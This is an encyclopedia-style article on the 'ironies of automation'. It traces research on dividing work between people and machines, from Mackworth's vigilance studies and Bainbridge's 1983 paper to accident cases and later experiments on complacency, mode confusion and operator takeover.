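# Ironies of automation: how human roles change in automated and data-driven systems

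## Dividing work between people and machines, 1948 to 1982

The ironies of automation are results of automating a task that are the opposite of what the designers intended. For example, a machine meant to relieve a worker can leave that worker with a harder job. The phrase is the title of a five-page paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Researchers have since applied the idea to cockpits, cars, hospitals, public offices and software agents. Bainbridge was responding to more than three decades of work on how to divide a job between a person and a machine, which is also the source of most of the vocabulary.

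Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person did before. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing it into sensing, computing and acting. A machine can do some of these steps without the others. An airliner's ground proximity warning system senses and computes but leaves the pilot to act, while an autopilot does all three.

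A pilot who flies by hand works inside a control loop, repeatedly reading the altimeter, comparing the reading with the desired altitude, and moving the controls. Once an autopilot runs that loop, the pilot's job becomes what engineers call supervisory control. The pilot sets the goal, watches the machine's progress toward it (monitoring), and steps in (takeover) or gives new instructions when necessary.

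Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must act or approve before a system's decision takes effect. People also use the term loosely for anyone who supervises a machine, which obscures a large difference in what happens when the person stops paying attention. A payment that needs a clerk's signature waits if the clerk falls asleep, but an aircraft on autopilot keeps flying with nobody checking it if the pilot does.

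### Watching for rare signals

Systematic research on monitoring began in the Second World War. British aircraft used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the radar operators missed more and more of the blips that indicated submarines as a watch went on, although they were extensively trained and clearly motivated. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025).

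In 1948 Mackworth published a laboratory version of the job, which used a blank white face with a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. About once every two minutes, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped a double step, and the watcher had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, writes that some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between.

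Detection by Mackworth's watchers fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch, according to the National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993). Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have found it. The watchers still detected signals after half an hour, though less often, so the curve does not support Bainbridge's later claim that half an hour is the limit of effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens. Later studies also found that at least half of the eventual loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

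Rest restored performance completely. A telephone call an hour into the watch, urging people to try harder, also restored it for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the call's effect to the interruption rather than the urging, because telling people beforehand to be especially attentive made no difference. Telling people how well they were doing did help.

What exactly declines is still in dispute. From the early 1960s psychologists analysed the missed signals with signal detection theory, which separates two quantities. One is sensitivity, written d′: the gap between the average strength of the evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent, divided by the spread of that evidence,

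d′ = (μ_signal − μ_noise) / σ.

The other is the criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the watcher reports anything. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that sensitivity held steady during a watch while the criterion grew stricter, so people became more reluctant to report signals they were unsure of. In the same year Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point to a third possibility, that the watcher sometimes stops looking for a while, which would be hard to tell from a mixture of the other two in the data. The difference matters for design because better training in when to report might help a reluctant watcher but will not help one who has stopped looking.

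People detect rare signals less reliably than common ones, so a machine that almost never fails gives the person monitoring it close to the worst conditions for catching a failure. A plain clock face is a poor model of a control room, however. When Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 sources to watch, the watchers' detection rate declined only slightly or not at all, even over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. The laboratory evidence justified a general distrust of human monitoring, but engineers could not use it to predict how often a particular operator at a particular panel would miss something.

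### The Fitts list

Engineers meanwhile needed a way to decide which jobs to hand over. The best-known answer came out of a study of American air traffic control by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out what people did better than the machines of the day and what those machines did better than people. The entries, which do not pair off row by row, were roughly these:

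| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
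| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a principle | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

Others drew from this "Fitts list" the design rule that each function should go to whichever side does it better. To apply the rule, an engineering psychologist started with what the system had to deliver, listed the functions this required, and judged whether a person or a machine would perform each one more reliably and cheaply. In air traffic control, for example, a machine would compute whether two aircraft were about to occupy the same block of space, and a controller would assess an emergency unlike any before it.

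Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than the rule implies. They called their comparison a starting point, described some of it as little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day be able to do. The warning was justified, since perceiving patterns, for example, no longer separates people from machines as it did in 1951. The rule has a second weakness, which better data would not fix. It assigns functions one at a time, so it does not ensure that the functions left to people add up to a job a person can do. Bainbridge, among others, later objected that the rule ignores how the person and the computer work together.

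The same 1951 study also contains an argument that much later automation ignored. It considered four possible roles for people in a future control system:

- none at all, because the system is fully automatic;
- monitoring an automatic system and taking over in emergencies;
- routinely performing certain critical functions while machines do the rest;
- running the system, with machines to analyse and display the data.

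The authors judged that "a monitoring system is one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. Citing Mackworth, they noted that people with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. They added that forcing the person monitoring to notice a fault when it occurred would not be enough, because nobody can make an intelligent decision about an emergency without knowing the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. They wanted people to have active, interesting tasks and machines to monitor people, for instance with equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same space. They also remarked that a pilot who relies too heavily on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

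Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the study, warned in his foreword that readers might question whether people are such poor monitors. Men were, after all, already monitoring electrical substations. The authors listed the claim as a hypothesis to be tested in power plants and military lookout posts.

### What gets left over

In much automation, engineers followed no list; they automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. Bainbridge described how a designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to eliminate the operator, but still leaves them the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate".

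The two approaches can produce quite different jobs. The Fitts rule assigns people the tasks they are good at, while the leftover approach assigns them whatever was too difficult or too expensive to automate, whether or not people do it well. These leftover tasks tend to be irregular, such as starting up a plant or dealing with a fault nobody predicted. Somebody also has to watch the automatic equipment, so people are given monitoring almost by default. The Fitts rule does not reliably prevent this, because an engineer who reads "flexible" in the left-hand column can easily conclude that the person should stand by for emergencies, a role that Fitts and his colleagues had warned against in 1951.

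### Levels of automation

Both approaches assign each function to either the person or the machine. Computers made that division too coarse. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) splits the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases: the design of displays and controls, then mathematical models of the whole control loop, including the operator, and then computers that help the operator decide or carry out the decision. Once a computer could propose, choose and act, designers needed terms for arrangements in which a person and a machine share a function.

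Sheridan and William Verplank supplied them while working on a rather specialised problem, the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully autonomous robots were not available. The compromise was a machine that could work alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person at the surface planned, gave orders, monitored and intervened. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels at which a person and a computer might divide a single decision. Four of them show the range:

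- Level 2: the computer works out the options, and the person chooses among them.
- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
- Level 10: the computer determines whether to do the job, does it, and determines whether to tell the person at all.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, though it looks small. At level 5 the machine acts only with the person's consent, which keeps the person strictly in the loop, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so an inattentive person in effect agrees to everything. Designers cannot use the scale to predict whether the person at level 6 will be paying attention, and would need research like Mackworth's for that. The idea of a ladder of levels has lasted, and the levels of driving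 automation that carmakers now use derive from it.

A manipulator that T. L. Brooks was developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s shows how supervisory control worked in practice. To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program that gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled gently. If the arm met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the program repeated. Once the program was recorded, the operator could start the sequence with one button, and could take back control by pulling on the hand controller or pressing a stop button. The hand controller stayed still while the computer moved the arm, so at takeover the controller and arm were in different positions, and the system had to reconcile them before the operator could safely steer.

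### Doubts on the flight deck

By 1980 these questions were most urgent in the cockpit. Microprocessors had become small and cheap, and fuel had become expensive. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, cited an analysis of one large airline in which a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 percent. Automation could easily save that much. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that the question was no longer whether a machine could perform a function but whether it should, and they suspected that cockpit automation had already gone past the optimal level.

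They credited the ground proximity warning, which the United States had made compulsory in 1974, with dramatically reducing crashes into terrain, despite its many false alarms. But they disputed the belief that a designer could remove human error by removing human tasks.

Their clearest example was a 1979 crash near Los Angeles. The aircraft, a twin-engine Nord 262, had a device that detected a loss of engine power on takeoff and automatically feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, the device feathered the propeller of a healthy engine, and the crew then shut down the other engine. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific, killing people on board.

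The crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972 raised the problem of monitoring. While the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet, the crew became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and they did not notice when the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft descended in a slow spiral and hit the ground, although the night was clear, the instruments were working and an altitude chime had sounded. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had failed at a single dull task, this crew failed because something else had taken all their attention. Wiener and Curry thought this the more typical problem in large aircraft, where pilots had a great deal to watch (a Boeing 747 had 455 separate warnings and alerts) and tended to deal with one thing at a time.

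Their own contribution to the theory was to distinguish automating control from automating monitoring. An autopilot controls the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, whereas a warning system does the monitoring while the pilot flies. A cockpit can have much of one kind of automation and little of the other. They associated the fully manual extreme with high workload and fatigue, and the fully automatic one with boredom, complacency and declining competence. They described lists of what people and machines do better as clichés, and asked instead about the drawbacks of including a person in a system or leaving one out.

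The case rested on accident reports, incident reports and conversations with crews and airline managers, which show how automation can go wrong but not how often, or whether aircraft with less of it would have done better. Wiener and Curry knew this, and they asked designers for care rather than a halt to cockpit automation, which they considered unrealistic. NASA also held a workshop on the question with industry, which produced further research questions and which Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener reported in *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*. Wiener and Curry's own list already included how quickly manual skills deteriorate without use, and whether a person who has been passively watching needs time to warm up before taking control. They also wondered whether a moderately reliable machine might be the most dangerous kind. Crews would stay practised at handling a machine that failed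 often, and would seldom need to handle one that almost never failed, but they would come to trust a machine somewhere in between and no longer be ready when it failed.

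## Bainbridge's argument of 1983

Wiener and Curry had asked about automation in cockpits. Bainbridge, then at University College London, gave a more general account of why automation leaves people with difficult jobs. She first presented it at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical manufacture and power generation, but also took examples from aircraft.

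In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and investigators found that operator errors had contributed. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2018) recounts that many managers, designers and regulators then wanted to remove human operators from such systems altogether. Strauch, a retired investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts Bainbridge among the writers who explained why this would make matters worse.

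Bainbridge started from the observation that automation seldom removes the operator completely. Even a highly automated electricity network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend it. In a chemical plant, normal running and shutdown may be automatic while operators still handle start-up and abnormal conditions manually. They then have little to do when the plant is running normally but must take control when the work is difficult. The operator's role may therefore become more important as control systems become more advanced.

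### What designers leave behind

Bainbridge saw two ironies in the designer's wish to eliminate an unreliable operator. One is that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them. Some kinds of error may be easier to discover than others, she wrote, and people may disagree about where an error began. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 are a later example. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe how Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training, although the new model contained software that could force it into a dive and that the pilots did not know about.

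The other irony is that operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to the displays, training or time they require.

Both rest on what Hollnagel and Dekker call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. They point out that Bainbridge did not address it explicitly. Most of the difficulties she described are nevertheless cases in which it fails, because the manual work had also kept the operator practised, informed and awake, which nobody had listed as one of its functions.

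### What a takeover demands

Operators in process control often make a step change, moving an output, such as a temperature, from one steady value to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments, and the output moves quickly and smoothly to the new value. With an inexperienced operator, it swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill deteriorates without use, especially knowing how large an adjustment to make (the gain) and when to make it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced again. She cited studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that measured the deterioration. Later researchers measured it in pilots and doctors.

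Simple arithmetic shows why a misjudged gain produces swings. Suppose each adjustment changes the temperature by *k* times the current error. The error that remains is then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error.

If a vessel is 10 degrees too cool and *k* is 0.8, the error shrinks to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. If *k* is 1.5, the vessel becomes 5 degrees too hot, then 2.5 degrees too cool, and settles slowly. If *k* is above 2, every swing is larger than the one before. Bad timing has a similar effect, since an operator who adjusts again before the instruments show the result of the first adjustment in effect doubles it.

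A skilled operator knows roughly what an adjustment will do and can act without waiting for the result. An operator who is out of practice has to wait, and then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last adjustment. Correcting wrong adjustments adds to the workload. This happens when something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

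Operators also need long-term knowledge of how the process behaves to work out a plan when something unfamiliar happens. According to Bainbridge, people acquire this knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the results, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is no substitute, because trainees lack a framework that gives the facts meaning. She reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. If that is right, a plant's good record in its first decade or two of automation is weak evidence of how it will perform after the former manual operators retire.

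Finally, the operator needs a picture of what the plant is doing now, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as which tank will need attention next. This picture takes time to build, and she noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from an automatic system at once doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information. Her figure describes a habit at shift changes and does not measure how long a takeover needs, which later experimenters studied directly.

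A cruise-ship accident that Strauch helped to investigate combined several of these problems. The captain and staff captain had set the automatic navigation system for the wrong sea conditions. When the ship began to wander, they silenced the alarms by raising the limit on how far it could turn. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew sharper, and the mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering. His corrections caused larger and larger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had predicted such swings. But the case does not show that the mate had lost a skill, since he also lacked the information he needed to understand what the ship was doing.

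### Watching a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge pointed out that if an operator only watches the automatics and calls a supervisor when they fail, the supervisor, without recent practice, will be no better prepared than the operator to take over. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought that a gap had formed in the flow of oil and twice pumped more oil into the broken pipe. The supervisors they called in accepted this diagnosis. They learned of the rupture, which had spilled over 800,000 gallons, only when a company employee at the site reported it more than 17 hours later.

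Bainbridge relied on Mackworth when she argued that people can monitor effectively for no more than half an hour. This overstates his results, but she needed only the weaker finding that people miss rare signals to conclude that an automatic alarm with a sound should do the monitoring. Somebody must still notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the rest.

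A more serious irony, in Bainbridge's view, is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which is difficult in a batch process, where temperatures and pressures have to follow a particular course over time. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so even a trained operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

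This argument is strongest where the only way to check a decision is to make it again. But many results are easier to check than to produce. For example, an operator who could not calculate the best heating schedule for a batch can still see that the vessel is about to overflow. Checking becomes impossible when a wrong decision looks as plausible as a right one until it is too late to correct, and how often that happens depends on the process.

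### Boredom, status and pay

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She did not give the operators' reasons, but took the story as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Skilled operators know that they can take over if necessary. Without that confidence, she thought, the job is one of the worst kinds, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility, yet offers no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that responsibility requires.

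Skill also gives workers status, inside the plant and outside it. When a company reduces a skilled job to monitoring, which Bainbridge called deskilling, the workers may insist on keeping their high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justifies.

Bainbridge's evidence on wellbeing came from a preliminary Dutch study of control-room work by C. L. Ekkers and colleagues. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was complex but controllable and the information about it was coherent. They reported more stress where the process moved fast and they often had to take actions that they could not carry out directly from the control panel. These are correlations, and healthier operators may have ended up in better plants. Still, they suggest that having less to do does not in itself benefit an operator. Poor health and low satisfaction also harm the employer,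 for example through absenteeism.

### Remedies that bring new problems

Bainbridge accepted that operators need alarms, even "alarms on alarms". A large plant also needs some automatic analysis of its alarms, or nobody will get to the right part of the plant in time. But too many flashing red lights confuse people. In 2009 the pilots of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic faced several speed and stall warnings at once. According to Strauch, this made it harder for them to work out that ice had blocked the speed sensors. Everyone on board died. People also silence alarms that sound too often, as a train crew did before a 1987 crash that killed 16 people.

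An older way of keeping operators attentive was to make them log instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another suggestion was to give operators more signals to detect. If the designer did this by making the computer fail more often, though, operators would stop trusting it.

A screen can show the correct value beside the actual one, but an operator will not watch it if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can work out the correct value could also compare the two and sound the alarm itself. Operators who depend on computer displays may also struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore liked a suggestion, which she called ironic but sensible, to wire the main instruments directly and use the computer's screens for detail.

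Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe starts to leak, a controller that holds the pressure steady pumps harder, and the pressure gauge shows nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit. Something similar happened in 1985 to a Boeing 747 flying at 41,000 feet from Taipei to San Francisco. One engine lost power, which pulled the nose to one side, and the autopilot compensated with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered only after the forces of the dive had pulled the landing gear out, which slowed the aircraft. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements as well as correct them. She also wanted them to fail obviously, because gradual failure, which engineers often praise, is harder to notice.

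If operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. The company then loses part of what it paid for. Bainbridge also mentioned a study by A. R. Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

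Bainbridge's simplest proposal for preserving skill was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that was impossible, they would need simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and operators can learn to recognise some faults from pictures of a control panel. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive, realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies, for instance by presenting faults known to the trainer but not the trainee.

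Written procedures also cannot cover every possibility, so the company expects operators to notice the gaps and fill them. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker find the same contradiction throughout the design of work: designers imagine a worker who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary", but plan only for the compliant part. They cite evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in unforeseen situations.

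Bainbridge also found complications in having the computer help a person who stays in control. If the operator only carries out the computer's instructions, a machine could do that more reliably. If the computer gives advice, the operator reacts more slowly than someone who worked out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in working them out. A display that makes the state of the plant obvious at a glance supports quick reactions, but Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn less about the plant from it, because people remember best what they have had to think about.

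The studies Bainbridge cited on sharing the workload had mixed results. In one, people did better without an autopilot when they controlled only one thing, but better with it in a busy cockpit simulator. This suggests that automation should help when the workload is high. But H. W. Sinaiko had observed that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer would want.

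### Why a reliable system may need more training

Bainbridge ended her discussion of skill with what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. In a hypothetical plant, four crews share the work of taking over from the automation equally. If engineers make the automation twenty times more reliable, each crew takes over about a twentieth as often and gets less practice.

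| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per year in the whole plant | 40 | 2 |
| Takeovers per year for each crew | 10 | 0.5 |
| Simulator sessions per year needed to give each crew ten practices | 0 | 38 |

Before the improvement, each crew took control ten times a year and so practised at no extra cost. Now it takes control once every two years. If there are ten equally common kinds of fault, a crew used to meet each kind about once a year and now meets it about once in twenty years, so some operators never meet it. To keep the crews as practised as before, the company has to pay for 38 simulator sessions a year, or 19 for every real takeover.

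The plant as a whole can become safer even though each takeover becomes riskier. Suppose practised crews mishandle 1 takeover in 100 and unpractised crews 1 in 10. The old plant had 0.4 mishandled takeovers a year, or one every two and a half years. The new one, without a simulator, has 0.2, or one every five years. It would be more dangerous than the old plant only if unpractised crews mishandled more than 1 takeover in 5. Simulator training reduces the figure to 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. Whether the training is worth its price depends on the damage a mishandled takeover does. It may not be worth it if the damage is a spoiled batch of paint, but it almost certainly is for a reactor.

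The example favors automation by assuming that the remaining takeovers are no harder than the old ones. Engineers tend to automate the easy cases first, so the two that remain each year may well be the hardest of the original forty.

### Where the argument applies

Each difficulty depends on conditions that hold in some systems and not in others. Bainbridge stated several of these conditions herself.

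| Difficulty | What it assumes | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Lost manual skill | A person must take control by hand and rarely does so otherwise | The system can shut itself down safely, or operators regularly run it by hand |
| Lost knowledge | Unforeseen faults occur, and operators learn mainly by controlling the process | Frequent alarms keep operators thinking about the process |
| No current picture | The operator must act at once | The process stays safe for several minutes |
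| Missed failures | Failures are rare, and only a person can notice them | A reliable alarm detects them, or they are obvious |
| Impossible checking | The operator cannot judge a result without repeating the decision | Results are easy to check |

Most of this list does not apply if stopping the process is simple and costs little. In that case, Bainbridge wrote, the automatic system should stop it, and the operators can then investigate without hurry. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable. A plant that can shut itself down must also be restarted, often by hand.

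Whether an operator can take over also depends on how fast a failure develops. When it leaves several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut the plant down by hand. When it leaves less time, operators can react faster if they have practised their responses until they are automatic, provided that the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every kind. Some failures, such as certain ones in a pressurised water reactor, develop within seconds and without warning, too fast for attention or practice to help. Bainbridge concluded that the response to these must be automated, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

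Computerized share trading is a clear modern case of both conditions. In *Flying by the seat of their pants*, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) note that a person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a light or a sound, while the fastest trades at the time took about 10 microseconds, so 15,000 to 20,000 trades could follow one another before a trader reacted. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using new software and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped the program. The cause is uncertain, but the explanation Baxter and Cartlidge find most convincing is that the firm had accidentally released a test program that kept buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one, and that did not report profits or losses.

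Unlike an aircraft, a market can pause. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes, prices stabilised only after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in one key contract for five seconds. American exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, which stopped trading in a major share for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10 percent within five minutes. These are a form of the automatic shutdown Bainbridge described, and they give people time to think. They work only if exchanges coordinate, because otherwise traders can move to one that is still open.

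### Later reassessments

Researchers have returned to the paper several times to check whether its problems persist. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed cases from three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also added an irony from cloud computing, where computing power has become so cheap that developers can buy it without going through their company's procedures, and the resulting systems may be less dependable. They concluded that the more people depend on technology and push it to its limits, the more they need skilled and practised staff as a last line of defence. They relied on published or reported cases, which they acknowledged could not show how widespread the problems were.

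Strauch matched accidents to Bainbridge's ironies and found some new ones. Poor performance at takeover does not always mean that a skill has faded, because automation can also conceal that an operator was never good enough. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed flight examinations before passing, and usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The pilot still had to control the speed on that aircraft. The captain let it fall too low in cloud and snow, and the aircraft stalled.

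Designers also add more functions than operators can learn. A 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights, without supervision. Knowing about an error does not necessarily prevent it. Crews landing in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013 all relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. In San Francisco, the throttle had stopped controlling the speed after a pilot reduced the thrust by hand. Nothing had malfunctioned, but neither the crew nor the airline's instructors knew that the throttle could do this. The airline also discouraged even occasional manual flying, which was Bainbridge's simplest remedy for fading skill.

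Strauch chose these accidents because they fitted the argument, and he did not count the flights on which automation prevented an accident. He did report that major airline accidents in the United States had become rarer. Two or three a year were not unusual around 1983, but by his account the two most recent fatal ones when he wrote had occurred in 2009 and 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, and singled out systems that warn pilots of high ground, bad weather and other aircraft. In Wiener and Curry's terms, these systems automate monitoring and leave the response to the pilot.

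Strauch still considered the ironies unresolved and doubted that anyone would resolve them soon. He argued that as long as developers cannot guarantee a system free of unexpected faults, regulators, companies and the public will insist on having a person there to handle them. The falling accident rate is consistent with his view because, as in the invented plant, failures can become rarer faster than people become worse at handling them.

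## Experiments on monitoring and takeover, 1993 to 2026

Bainbridge's paper contained no new experiments. From the early 1990s, psychologists tested claims like hers about attention by running simulations in which they could make the automation fail at planned times and record what people did next.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. An automatic routine watched the gauges and corrected pointers that drifted from their normal positions. Sometimes it missed one, and the participant had to notice the drift and press a key.

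*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), from the same laboratory, had described the design a year earlier. The experiment tested 24 adults in four half-hour sessions, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. In one group, the automated routine consistently caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. In a second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed, but also told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks.

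In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group with changing reliability caught more of the malfunctions that the routine had missed. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the group with steady reliability improved but did not catch up.

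The number of failures cannot explain this gap, because both groups had an average of 4.5 malfunctions to catch every ten minutes. Participants with steady reliability had either 2 or 7 throughout, while those with changing reliability alternated between 2 and 7. Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 56 or 88 percent of malfunctions. Wiener and Curry had wondered whether a moderately reliable machine might be the most dangerous kind. This comparison does not support that idea, but both rates are far below what anyone would accept in a real cockpit.

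Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. They explained it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way.

In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. The problem therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth had found in people with nothing else to do. Participants who also had other tasks could watch the gauges, but they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more.

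### Losing the picture

Bainbridge had written that operators need a current picture of the plant, which she called working storage and researchers now usually call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who did much to define the term, divided it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. One of her methods for measuring it is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as how high the aircraft is and whether it is climbing.

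In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The system's control over the decisions ranged from none to full, depending on the group. When the system failed and everyone had to decide unaided, people who had worked with more automation took longer, and they had understood the situation less well before the failure. The loss was smaller among those who had kept some part in the decisions.

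This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to passivity, since people process information less thoroughly when they receive a decision than when they have to make it. The sessions were too short for anyone to have lost a skill, so a takeover can go badly long before the operator loses any skill.

An attentive operator can also misunderstand what the machine is doing. Many automatic systems have several modes, and the same input can mean different things in each. Operators can mistake one mode for another, which researchers call mode confusion. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most widely accepted explanation is that the crew entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended about four times as fast as they intended.

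In an experiment published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 on a flight designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots handled most routine tasks without trouble but had more difficulty keeping track of the active mode and predicting what the system would do next, especially in unusual situations with little time. Sarter and Woods could describe the gaps in the pilots' knowledge, but without a comparison group using simpler equipment, they could not determine how much those gaps reduced safety.

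The 2013 San Francisco crash showed that an automation mode can mislead a crew even when nothing has broken. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, treats such accidents as interface failures because the cockpit did not make clear to the pilots what the automation was doing. If that is right, the main remedy is better displays, since telling pilots to monitor more carefully will not help much if what they see is ambiguous.

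### Following advice, and following silence

In the Parasuraman experiments, the automation acted by itself. Other systems give advice, and people who rely on it can make errors of omission or commission. They make an error of omission when they fail to respond to a problem because the system did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow wrong advice.

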